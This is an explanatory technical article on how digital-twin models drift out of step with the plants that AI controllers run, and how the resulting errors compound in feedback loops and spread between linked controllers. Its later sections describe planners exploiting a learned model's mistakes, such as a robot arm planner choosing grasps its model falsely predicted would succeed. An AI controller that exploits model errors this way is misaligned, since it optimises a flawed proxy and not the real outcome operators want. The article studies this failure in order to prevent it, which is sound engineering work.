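# Model drift in AI controllers that rely on digital twins, and how their errors spread

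## What a digital twin controller is and how its model goes out of date

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a reactor, a building or a wind turbine. Engineers call the physical system the plant. Sensor data keep the model up to date, and people or machines use it to guide decisions about the plant. An AI controller chooses its actions with a learned model, a learned policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) or both, and some AI controllers rely on a digital twin to do so. These twin-based controllers work well only while the twin matches the plant. But plants wear, sensors lose their calibration and operators run equipment in new ways. Drift is the resulting difference, gradual or sudden, between the model's assumptions and how the plant or its sensors now behave. The model-plant mismatch is the difference at any given moment, whatever its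 cause.

Mismatch matters more in a controller than in a forecast because the controller works in a closed loop, where its actions change the plant and the resulting measurements shape its next actions. A wrong model leads to a wrong action, and the plant's response to that action becomes part of the data that update the twin.

### Digital models, shadows and twins

The term "digital twin" emerged from NASA planning work around 2010, according to the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), but control engineers and weather forecasters had long combined models with live data. The National Academies define a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics a system, is "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can make predictions, and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways between the system and its virtual representation.

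That two-way flow separates a twin from two simpler systems that are often called twins too. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the manufacturing literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins. With a digital model, people move data between the plant and the computer by hand. With a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the plant to the computer but not back. With a digital twin, data flow automatically in both directions. For example, a wind turbine simulation is a digital model if an engineer loads it with last month's readings, a shadow if the turbine's sensors feed it continuously, and a twin if its results also set the angle of the blades.

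Definitions of a digital twin differ on whether a human can carry the decision back to the plant. The National Academies' definition allows this, while the stricter scheme requires an automatic link. The broader definition is more useful for studying drift, because an operator who acts on an outdated forecast changes the plant just as an automatic command would.

Many systems called digital twins are not full twins. Kritzinger and colleagues found little literature on full twins in 2018. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a later survey, which found that fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the virtual side to the physical one. Much of the published work on "digital twins" therefore provides evidence about forecasting, but little about what happens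 when a controller acts on a wrong forecast.

### One control cycle, step by step

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A tank of liquid gains 2 °C a minute from a chemical reaction, and cold water in a surrounding jacket carries heat away. In the twin's model, each percentage point of opening on the cooling valve removes 0.05 °C a minute:

next temperature = present temperature + 2 − (0.05 × valve opening)

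The target is 80 °C. The cycle starts with a thermometer reading of 81 °C. The controller then estimates the state, meaning the quantities the model needs to predict what follows. Because readings are noisy and some quantities have no sensor, an estimator such as a Kalman filter blends each new reading with the model's previous forecast, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the estimate is also 81 °C. The model then predicts the result of each possible action. A valve opening of 40% would hold the tank at 81 °C, and 60% would bring it down to 80 °C. The controller chooses 60% and applies it.

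A minute later the thermometer reads 80.6 °C. The residual is the difference between a measurement and the model's prediction of it, in this case 80.6 − 80 = +0.6 °C. One residual of that size could be noise, but a long run of residuals on the same side of zero suggests that the model is wrong. In this tank the model is wrong because mineral deposits in the jacket have cut the cooling effect from 0.05 to 0.04.

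Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, builds such a comparison into an AI supervisor for a simulated chemical plant. The supervisor receives a model prediction that starts from the plant's state an hour earlier, compared with current measurements, and a gap between the two flags a disturbance that no sensor measures directly. (Alhazmi also uses "residual" for a change in the gap between two sensors that ought to move together, which is a different check.)

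### Two ways to choose the action

With only one valve and one minute to consider, the choice was trivial. Real controllers have many inputs, and their actions have effects that last for hours. Model predictive control deals with this by using the model to plan several steps ahead, applying only the first action, and then planning again from the new measurements. At each step a solver looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, typically

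cost = sum over the planned steps of [weight₁ × (predicted value − target)² + weight₂ × (control effort)²]

subject to limits on the plant and on the actions. Replanning gives the controller a fresh starting point at every step, but the model that it plans with stays the same unless something updates it. Some versions allow for error explicitly. Robust model predictive control keeps within the limits for every disturbance in an assumed range, and the stochastic version caps the probability of breaking them. As Chen and colleagues point out, both depend on how accurate the models of the plant and of the uncertainty are, so the safety margin can go out of date too.

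Reinforcement learning does most of its computation before the controller enters service. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts a policy to maximise the expected total reward over time. Trial and error on a real reactor would be slow and dangerous, so the program often practises on the twin instead. Once in service, the policy turns the current state into an action with very little computation. Engineers can also train a network to copy the decisions of a model predictive controller that is too slow to run live.

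Drift affects the two methods differently. If engineers correct the tank model from 0.05 to 0.04, a model predictive controller uses the new figure at its next step. A policy trained on the old twin keeps choosing actions suited to a clean jacket until someone retrains it or supplies the new figure as one of its inputs. The National Academies' *Feedback Flow from Virtual to Physical* (2024) describes a gap between the theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning, which hold in simplified settings, and methods that work in practice. It adds that continual updates to a twin make the problem worse.

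### Where the controller sits in a plant

An AI controller in a chemical plant usually acts through simpler controllers that move the valves. These regulators, mostly PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, form the bottom layer of the usual hierarchy, and each holds one quantity, such as a flow or a level, at a target called the setpoint. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes two layers above them. Real-time optimisation calculates the most economical setpoints, and a supervisory layer, usually model predictive control, applies them through the regulators, which respond within seconds. A learned component can replace either of the upper layers. Each layer depends on the one below it, as the engineering institute AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* explains.

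Skogestad argues in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that engineers can control complex processes by combining simple elements, with only limited information about the process. On this view, the upper layers don't need elaborate models. A plant run this way therefore has fewer model details that can go out of date.

In Alhazmi's simulated plant, the regulators act every 36 seconds. The AI supervisor, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, acts when a new alarm sounds or at a check every two hours, with at least 15 minutes between decisions. It can move nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers have already designed, run approved procedures or order a shutdown, but it cannot send commands directly to a valve. Other designs also pass the supervisor's setpoints through a limiter that restricts how fast they can change, as in *Safety-Gated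 Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026).

A separate layer of protection sits below these limits on the supervisor. Alhazmi's plant shuts down if reactor pressure passes 3,000 kPa or reactor temperature passes 175 °C, whatever the supervisor proposes. The British safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes trips, which return equipment to a safe state after it leaves its safe limits, from interlocks, which block actions that might start a hazard. HSE wants both to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and wants designers to account for anything they share with it, such as a sensor or a power supply. If a control system is not classed as safety-related, HSE does not accept a claimed failure rate lower than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years.

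Independent checks matter because some of the other checks rely on the twin itself. In Alhazmi's system, a six-hour simulation tests each setpoint change the supervisor proposes before it takes effect, but the same simulator also produces the forecasts the supervisor uses. Alhazmi gave that simulator the exact state of the plant and the full course of the disturbance in order to study the quality of the decisions in isolation. In a real plant with an outdated twin, the proposal and its test would share the same error. A pressure trip with its own sensor would not share that error, but it also would not stop a setpoint that wastes energy or spoils the product while staying well inside the safe limits, and much of the harm from drift could be of this kind.

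### Four ways for the model to go out of date

People usually picture drift as a change in the plant itself. This can be wear, such as the deposits in the cooling jacket, or a repair. Suppose the twin has adapted to the dirty jacket and now uses 0.04. When a maintenance crew cleans the jacket, the true figure returns to 0.05 and the corrected model is wrong again. The National Academies warn that after larger modifications, engineers may have to redefine and rebuild the virtual representation.

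A sensor that loses its calibration is harder to catch. If the jacket is clean but the tank's thermometer drifts downward by 0.01 °C a minute, it reads 1 °C low after 100 minutes. The controller holds the reading at 80 °C, so the liquid is at 81 °C. Each one-minute prediction starts from the faulty reading, and the next reading contains almost the same fault, so the residual is only −0.01 °C, too small to distinguish from noise. Against a forecast made an hour earlier, the residual would be −0.6 °C. Whether a residual reveals a slow fault therefore depends on how far ahead the model was predicting, and a fault that stops growing can vanish from the residuals.

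A model can also go out of date without any fault in the plant, when the plant moves outside the conditions that the training data covered. Suppose the tank's model was trained on valve openings between 30% and 60%. A more vigorous reaction now needs an opening of 90%, where this valve passes little extra water. The model extends its linear fit and predicts cooling of 4.5 °C a minute, but the jacket delivers only 3.5 °C a minute.

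Even with a perfect model, a twin can be wrong if its data arrive late. If readings take two minutes to arrive while the tank is cooling by 1 °C a minute, the twin shows 82 °C when the liquid has already reached 80 °C, and the controller keeps cooling it. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, therefore treat the connection that synchronises plant and model as one of a twin's four basic components, along with the plant, the model and the data layer.

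The four causes can be hard to tell apart from the data alone. Chen and colleagues note that a wrong parameter, missing physics and a poorly trained network can each explain the same discrepancy, and each needs a different repair.

### Drift as a change in probabilities

Statisticians define drift as a change over time in the joint distribution P(x, y), whatever the physical cause. Here x stands for the model's inputs (the tank's temperature and valve opening) and y for the quantity it predicts (the next temperature). Because P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), drift must involve a change in P(x), P(y|x) or both.

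If only P(x) changes, the plant receives different inputs but responds to any given input as before. This is covariate shift, and the tank with its valve at 90% is an example. If P(y|x) changes, the same input leads to a different result, as in the tank with the dirty jacket. Chen and colleagues call this concept drift. Other papers use the term more broadly. *CaDrift* (2026) applies it to both changes, calling the first "virtual" and the second "real", and *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses it for any change in the distribution, including one caused by new equipment or a drifting sensor.

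*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) explains the distinction in terms of causes. Covariate shift can come from something that affects the inputs, such as a hot summer that makes a plant work its cooling harder, while the mechanism that turns inputs into results stays the same. A correct model should in principle survive this, but a learned model is correct only near its training data. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of additive manufacturing, notes that a change in the input distribution P(x) can expose errors the model already had, and that a monitor for concept drift may then respond even though the plant has not changed.

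Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In *CaDrift*, abrupt drift happens in a single time step, incremental drift adds a slight change at every step, and recurrent drift brings back earlier conditions. Replacing a valve could cause abrupt drift, gradual fouling of a jacket could cause incremental drift, and the yearly cycle of river temperature could cause recurrent drift.

These definitions fit a closed loop imperfectly. Suppose the controller of the fouled tank keeps using 0.05, and each minute picks the valve opening that should bring the next reading to 80 °C. The tank settles at 80.5 °C with the valve at 50%, instead of the 40% a clean jacket would need. The change in P(y|x) has changed P(x), because the controller generates part of x. With the slipping thermometer, by contrast, readings stay at 80 °C and respond to the valve almost exactly as before, so the recorded distributions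 hardly change while the liquid gets steadily hotter.

### Why a learned model can fail without any sign

A neural network applies fixed arithmetic to any input and returns a number. An output of 4.5 looks the same whether or not the network is extrapolating. An engineer can check the parameters of a physics-based model, such as the cooling effect of the jacket, against the equipment, but a network may have no small set of physically meaningful quantities to check.

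Engineers accept this in exchange for speed. The National Academies found that trusted, detailed models will often be too slow to support a twin's decisions, and that fast learned models are harder to validate and explain. Zech and David describe a twin of a port structure. Its builders ran a detailed physical simulation under various loads, then trained a network on the results because the simulation could not have kept up with live sensor data.

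Some networks also output an estimate of their uncertainty. Several common methods measure how well the training data covered a region of inputs. They can give a useful warning when the plant enters a region the data covered poorly, although Chen and colleagues stress that the size of the estimate depends on design choices and may need separate calibration. These methods are much less useful for detecting concept drift in regions the data covered well. If the network was trained on thousands of examples with the valve near 50%, its estimated uncertainty there will stay low even after the jacket fouls, because the estimate is based on examples from before the fouling.

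The remaining safeguard is to compare predictions with actual outcomes, but those outcomes may be measured late or never. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for coordination between people and AI controllers, notes that the standard account of drift detection assumes one model with one output and a continuous stream of correct answers. A tank's next temperature reading arrives within a minute, but a product's quality may be unknown until a laboratory tests it, and the thickness of a deposit may stay unknown until someone opens the equipment. A policy that outputs only actions provides no forecast to check unless engineers run a predictive model alongside it.

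Even a steady supply of measurements tests the model only under the conditions in which the plant has recently operated. Engineers can plan offline tests to cover the whole operating range, but Chen and colleagues explain that checks during operation may provide evidence about only a narrow part of it. A twin could predict routine production accurately for months and still be badly wrong about a rapid shutdown, and no residual would show the error until the plant had to shut down rapidly.

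## Theory: when feedback corrects a model error and when it makes it worse

A controller that keeps measuring the results of its actions can bring a plant to its target even when its digital twin's model is badly wrong. Once the model error exceeds a certain size, however, the same feedback produces growing oscillations. Feedback can also make things worse when the sensor is faulty, because it hides the fault. A simple tank shows all three effects.

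### A wrong estimate of the valve's effect

Suppose a controller has to keep the level of a tank at a target. Let x(t) be the deviation from the target at step t, in centimetres, and let u(t) be the controller's adjustment to the inflow. The level follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + b × u(t)

where b is the true effect of one unit of adjustment. The twin contains an estimate of that effect, b̂ = 1, and the controller uses it to set

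u(t) = −(k/b̂) × x(t)

Here k is the fraction of the deviation that the controller tries to remove in one step. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x(t+1) = (1 − k × b/b̂) × x(t)

so every step multiplies the deviation by the same factor. If the twin is right and k = 1, the factor is zero and the deviation disappears in one step.

Now suppose engineers fit a larger inflow valve and nobody updates the twin. The true effect b rises while b̂ stays at 1, and the factor changes as follows:

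| True effect b | Factor with k = 1 | Factor with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

With k = 1 and b = 1.5, a deviation of 10 cm becomes −5 cm, then 2.5 cm, then −1.25 cm. The controller overshoots every time, but the level still settles. At b = 2 the level keeps swinging between 10 cm above and 10 cm below the target. At b = 2.5 each swing is 50% larger than the one before, so after ten steps the deviation is about 58 times its original size, unless the tank overflows or the valve reaches its limit first.

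With k = 0.5, the same true effect of 2.5 is harmless, because the deviation shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. In general, the deviation dies out only if k × b/b̂ lies between 0 and 2, so the true effect can be up to 2/k times the twin's estimate, which is twice the estimate for k = 1 and four times for k = 0.5. Engineers call this allowance a stability margin. Lowering k widens the margin but slows the correction. When the twin is right, the controller with k = 0.5 needs seven steps to remove 99% of a deviation, while the controller with k = 1 removes the deviation in one step.

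Choosing a small k does not help if the twin has the wrong sign for the valve's effect. If someone reconnects the valve in reverse, b is negative, so the factor is above 1 for every positive k and the level keeps moving away from the target.

Successful feedback also makes the model error harder to detect. The residual in this tank is −k × (b/b̂ − 1) × x(t), so it shrinks along with the deviation. In the case with k = 1 and b = 1.5, the residuals after a 10 cm disturbance are −5 cm, 2.5 cm, −1.25 cm and so on, and the tenth is below 0.01 cm. The error in the twin has not changed, but its predictions are almost exact until something disturbs the level again.

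### Stability margins in other plants

This tank stays where it is when the controller does nothing. Some plants don't. In a reactor whose reaction speeds up as it warms, a small deviation grows by itself. Suppose it grows by 20% a step:

x(t+1) = 1.2 × x(t) + b × u(t)

The deviation now dies out only if k × b/b̂ lies between 0.2 and 2.2. If fouling cuts the true effect to 0.3 while the twin still uses 1, the deviation grows by 5% a step under the cautious controller with k = 0.5 but still shrinks under the bolder one with k = 1. In an unstable plant, reacting too weakly can be as dangerous as reacting too strongly, and which risk applies depends on whether the true effect has drifted below or above the twin's estimate.

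Control theorists have long looked for margins that hold for whole classes of plant. Rudolf Kalman showed in 1964 that the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a sum of squared deviations and squared control effort for a linear plant, has guaranteed margins. John Doyle showed in 1978 that this guarantee disappears when the controller estimates the plant's state with a Kalman filter, as many twins do. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* that guarantees like Kalman's cover only errors with a particular structure, and that an optimal controller can be fragile to other errors.

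Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, analysed a model predictive controller that plans as if its model were exact. They derived a limit on the error in the model's parameters, below which the controller still brings the true plant to its target. They also showed that this error affects the best prediction horizon, the number of steps that the controller plans ahead. Longer plans are better when the model is perfect, but they give the error in an imperfect model more steps in which to accumulate, so the best horizon is a compromise.

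Moldenhauer and colleagues improved on this with a limit that does not tighten as the horizon grows. They define the mismatch as the largest value of

|model's next state − plant's next state| / (|x| + |u|)

which for the tank is simply |b − b̂|. If this number is small enough, the deviation shrinks exponentially, even for an infinite horizon. The central step of the proof is that a stabilising controller keeps pulling the state towards the target, where a proportional error is small, and this offsets the accumulation of errors along the plan.

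These theorems prove that some model error is tolerable, but they are too conservative to tell an operator how much drift is safe. Moldenhauer and colleagues tested theirs on an inverted pendulum, a rod balancing on its end. The only mismatch, about 1.5 millionths, came from approximating the pendulum's equations numerically. At that mismatch, their theorem guarantees stability for every horizon of 45 steps or more, while the earlier theorem guarantees it only for a small range of horizons. By comparison, the tank with k = 1 tolerates any true effect less than double the estimate.

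Both theorems also assume that the model is exact at the target. If the level is on target and the controller makes no adjustment, the model has to predict correctly that nothing will change. A model with a wrong b̂ still meets this condition, because b̂ is multiplied by an adjustment of zero. An unmodelled leak or inflow violates it, and Liu and colleagues state that a bias does too.

### Steady disturbances and integral action

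Suppose an unnoticed inflow adds 1 cm to the tank at every step, and b and b̂ are both 1. The level rises until the controller's correction cancels the inflow. It settles 2 cm above the target with k = 0.5 and 1 cm above with k = 1. The plant is stable but permanently off target, and here a more cautious controller, with a smaller k, makes the error larger.

The usual remedy is integral action. The controller accumulates its past errors, or estimates the disturbance from the residuals, and adds a correction that keeps changing until the offset is gone. In the tank, the residual is +1 cm at every step, so a controller that plans for that extra 1 cm cancels the inflow and returns the level to its target. *Physical AI* (2026) describes integral action as the simplest case of a principle that Francis and Wonham proved in 1976. The principle is that a controller can cancel a disturbance exactly,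 despite small errors in the plant's parameters, only if its feedback path contains a model that can generate that disturbance. An estimate of a constant is therefore enough for a steady inflow, but not for one that rises and falls through the day.

A model predictive controller needs a disturbance model, with one estimated disturbance for each measured output, to gain integral action. According to *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden, 2026), planning changes in valve position instead of the positions themselves is not enough on its own, although it is commonly believed to be.

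Integral action reduces the stability margin because estimating the disturbance adds a second path through which the controller reacts to its own actions. If the tank's controller subtracts the latest residual in full at every step, the limit on b/b̂ falls from 2/k to 4/(2 + k). For k = 0.5, the limit drops from 4 to 1.6, so a ratio of 2.5, which was harmless before, now makes the deviation more than double at each step. Averaging the residuals over many steps restores much of the margin, but the offset then takes longer to disappear. Using residuals to correct the twin's parameters involves a similar trade-off between speed and stability.

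### How feedback hides a biased sensor

Now give the tank a correct model and a faulty sensor that reads too high by a constant amount β. The controller sees the reading y(t) = x(t) + β instead of the true deviation. It adjusts the inflow until the reading is zero, which happens when

x = −β

If the sensor reads 3 cm too high, the true level ends up 3 cm below the target and stays there. The value of k affects only how quickly this happens, and a more aggressive controller gets there sooner.

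The residual gives no sign of it. Adding β to both sides of the tank's equation shows how the readings behave:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b × u(t)

The bias cancels, leaving the equation for a healthy sensor. With b̂ = b, the twin therefore predicts every reading exactly, both while the level is moving to the wrong value and after it gets there. The only exception is a residual of 3 cm at the step when the bias appears. If the bias grows slowly, like that of the drifting thermometer described earlier, the residuals are too small to distinguish from the noise.

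Retraining the twin on data from the same sensor does not help either, because the data contain no information about where the true zero lies. The readings do contain the correct relationship between adjustments and changes in level, so the retrained model has the correct b and passes any test on data from that sensor.

Integral action does not solve the problem, because it guarantees only that the measured output reaches its setpoint. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes this in an electrolyser, where an uncorrected sensor fault brings the measured current to its setpoint instead of the true current. In the car air conditioner simulated in *Fault Tolerant Control of Automotive Air Conditioning Systems using a GIMC Structure* (2017), a 5 kPa sensor fault left the measured pressure on target and the true pressure 5 kPa off.

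The cancellation is complete because the tank is an integrating plant, meaning that it stays at whatever level it reaches. The method that Heinze Faro and colleagues propose, which estimates a constant error in each output, excludes integrating plants for this reason. In a tank that loses 10% of its deviation at each step, the bias does leave a mark:

y(t+1) = 0.9 × y(t) + b × u(t) + 0.1 × β

A 3 cm bias now causes a residual of 0.3 cm at every step. An unmodelled inflow of 0.3 cm a step, with an unbiased sensor, would produce the same readings. The controller should cancel a real inflow, but if the cause is the sensor, cancelling the supposed inflow moves the true level away from the target. Heinze Faro and colleagues note that a controller cannot reliably estimate more disturbances than it has measured outputs, so one level sensor cannot separate the two explanations. The engineers need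 other information, such as readings from a second gauge or from flow meters on the pipes.

### Predictions many steps ahead

The tank's controller looked only one step ahead. Model predictive control may look dozens of steps ahead, and it usually does so by feeding each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. Two things then add to the error. The model makes a fresh mistake at each step, and it also carries forward the mistakes it has already made. If the fresh mistake is at most Δ, and one application of the model stretches an existing error by a factor of at most K, then

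error after the next step ≤ K × present error + Δ

Repeating this n times from a correct starting point gives

error after n steps ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound for plants with random behaviour. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The factor K can be that of the model or that of the plant, whichever is smaller. *ATLAS* (2026) gives a short proof of a version for deterministic predictions. The effect of K is large:

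| Stretching factor K | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 × Δ | 5 × Δ |
| 1 | 10 × Δ | 50 × Δ |
| 1.2 | 26 × Δ | about 45,500 × Δ |

Asadi and colleagues showed that the bound is tight for linear deterministic models, meaning the error can reach it. The tank is an example with K = 1. If b is 1.5, b̂ is 1 and the controller adjusts the inflow by one unit for ten steps, the twin predicts a rise of 10 cm and the level rises by 15 cm. The error of 5 cm is ten times the one-step error of 0.5 cm.

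This bound applies to forecasts for a fixed list of actions, so it does not imply that the plant goes off course. A controller that measures the level and replans after each step never carries out the full ten-step list, which is why the tank with b = 1.5 settles even though its long forecasts are poor.

Simulations support the distinction between stable and unstable plants. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks on simulated linear systems and varied how close the systems were to instability. The prediction error soon levelled off in the stable systems, grew quickly in those near instability, and grew too fast to plot in the unstable ones. The plant's dynamics influenced the error more than the other factors they studied, which included noise and network design.

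Engineers can also train a model to predict several steps ahead directly. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out when this reduces error for stable linear systems. If the sensors measure the complete state, a one-step model applied repeatedly has the lowest error for a given large amount of data. If the sensors miss part of the state and the model does not account for the missing part, a direct multi-step model has an error at least as low, and sometimes much lower, however much data there is. A twin with no measurements of the deposits in a pipe is closer to this second case. But direct models need more data, because each recorded run supplies only one training example, as *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes. This is a problem after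 a plant has changed, when there are few recordings of its new behaviour.

Multi-step training can also fail to fix instability. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), a model of a simulated cart balancing a pole had a steadily growing error despite multi-step training, until the researchers added a constraint on how it represented the state. Good forecasts did not guarantee good control either. With one of the models, a planner that samples many possible actions succeeded in every trial, but a linear-quadratic regulator failed in all of them.

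Errors can also compound in an unstable plant when the controller uses no forecasting model during operation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) considers policies that learn by copying an expert, as when a network copies a slow model predictive controller. It proves that in some unstable systems the copy's small errors grow exponentially with the length of the run, even though the expert keeps the same system stable. Giving the copy a memory of past states or letting it act randomly does not prevent this growth. The proof uses specially constructed worst-case systems, so other unstable plants may behave differently.

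### When an optimiser favours the model's mistakes

The compounding bound assumes that the one-step error stays below Δ for every state and action. A learned model rarely meets that condition far from its training data, and an optimiser may choose actions there. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) therefore calls for fast approximate models that predict well across all possible decisions as well as all possible plant states.

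The problem arises even when a model is not optimistic on average. Suppose a twin estimates the profit from 100 equally good production plans, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1,000. The plan with the highest estimate will on average look about £2,500 better than it is, because the optimiser selects the plan with the largest overestimate. With ten plans, the figure is about £1,500. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, proves a version of it for planners that use a learned model.

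*SAFER* also proves that the loss from choosing the wrong plan depends on the model's errors at only two plans, the one chosen and the one that is truly best. More computation reduces the chance of missing the plan with the highest estimate, but does not reduce those two errors. A controller can therefore choose badly with a twin that has excellent average accuracy, or choose well with one that is inaccurate for most plans. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers nevertheless commonly judge fast approximate models by their accuracy on stored data, without testing how much the models contribute to decisions.

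Drift can create such errors where the model used to be right, or move the plant into conditions where the model was always wrong. In the earlier cooling example, the twin overestimated the effect of a nearly open valve by 1 °C a minute. If the optimiser can either open the valve or slow the reaction, this error biases it towards opening the valve.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether engineers can rule out such mistakes altogether. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real system. It proves that, on any sufficiently rich set of policies, a model must reverse at least one pair unless it ranks them all exactly as the real system does. (The proof sets aside the trivial case in which all policies are equally good.) This holds even among policies that are close to the best. The theorem does not show that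 the reversal is large, or that an optimiser will run into it.

The paper also gives a condition under which all reversals are small. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let δ be the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to the next state. No reversal larger than ε can occur if

effective planning horizon < √(ε/δ)

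where the effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that count in the decision. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 10 steps. If drift raises δ to 0.04, it falls to 5.

The rule is hard to apply to a physical plant because it assumes a finite number of states and actions, and its measure of error, δ, ignores how far apart the predicted and actual outcomes are. If the twin predicts a level of 80.0 cm with certainty and the tank is certain to reach 80.1 cm, the two distributions do not overlap, so δ takes its maximum value of 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to little more than one step, although feedback would easily correct such an error. Asadi and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for the distance between outcomes.

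Experimental evidence on how much optimisers exploit models is mixed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, which it attributes to the short horizon and to replanning at each step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 units of return with a 10-step horizon and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. Some of that optimism came from how the researchers had trained the estimate of future reward, and the 10-step figures pooled more models than the 30-step figures did. The researchers found no evidence that their main planner, which combined gradients with sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

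*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a simulated robot arm had to move cubes. The learned model sometimes predicted that a cube would attach itself to the arm even though the grasp had missed, and the planner chose such grasps. Better search could not fix this. Replanning with a fixed model has the same limitation, because each new plan starts from the cube's true position but relies on the same false prediction about grasping. The researchers had to run the planner, collect its failures and retrain both the model and the planner on the results. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another, but the researchers could not say when the planner would start exploiting new errors.

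## Theory: how an error passes between linked controllers

Controllers in a real plant share pipes, power lines, forecasts and software, so an error in one controller can act as a disturbance to another. Whether the error dies out depends on the links as well as the controllers, so two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when linked.

### Routes from one controller to another

Many twins take their inputs from other models. Some are chains of modules in which each module's output feeds the next, as *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) describes. Twins in different companies also exchange data. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2026), in *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems*, give the example of a supplier whose twin reports capacity in units per eight-hour shift. An assembler's twin divides the figure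 by eight to get an hourly rate. The supplier then switches to hourly figures without telling the assembler. If the supplier makes 120 units an hour, the reported figure changes from 960 to 120, and the assembler's twin, still dividing by eight, expects 15 an hour. The message still has the right format and a believable value. Both companies' models of their own plants are correct, and only the conversion between them is wrong. Sekar and Nezamoddini reviewed 32 studies of connected twins and found none that repaired such a conversion while the twins were running.

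Retraining can entrench this kind of error. A planner that learns from results would adjust its decisions to compensate for the poor plans, which would hide the fault in the conversion. If it learns to plan for eight times the stated rate, an engineer who later corrects the conversion would create an eightfold error in the other direction. The supplier's twin could also learn from the assembler's reduced orders and forecast low demand, and the supplier might then cut output until the false figure became true. These effects are hypothetical, because none of the 32 studies combined a learning controller with an explicit conversion between companies.

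A wrong forecast can also spread through the plans that people and other software follow. In *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, Addington (2026) imagines a drifted twin that orders raw materials for a product line cancelled the day before. Security software would not block the order because it comes from an authorised system, and the warehouse would make room for materials that nobody needs. Maintenance schedules can go wrong in the same way. In the tank with the fouled cooling jacket, a twin that still assumes a clean jacket would forecast that cleaning can wait. Meanwhile, the controller would open its valve further, leaving less water for other equipment on the same main.

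Protective equipment can pass a disturbance on even when it works as designed. When a power line trips, its current moves to parallel lines, which may overload and trip in turn, as in the North American blackout of 2003. A sudden loss of demand can spread trouble as well. In July 2026 a line failed in Virginia, in the area run by the grid operator PJM, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to their backup generators. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and data centres drawing another 1,099 MW disconnected in response. The cascade stopped there. (PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves.)

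### The same error in many controllers at once

Controllers that share a twin can fail together without affecting one another, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose ten buildings each forecast their own electricity demand, with a typical error of 10 kW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total forecast is typically wrong by about 32 kW (√10 × 10). If all ten use one twin that makes every forecast wrong by 10 kW in the same direction, the total is wrong by 100 kW.

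A wildfire in California in 2016 exposed a shared error in solar power plants, described in the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America. A fault on a power line briefly distorted the voltage. Many inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, calculated from the distorted signal that the grid's frequency had fallen below 57 Hz, although it never went below 59.867 Hz. They were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at such a low frequency, and about 700 MW of solar power disconnected because of the error. The inverters shared this rule as well as the wrong estimate because many manufacturers had read a reliability standard as requiring an instant trip.

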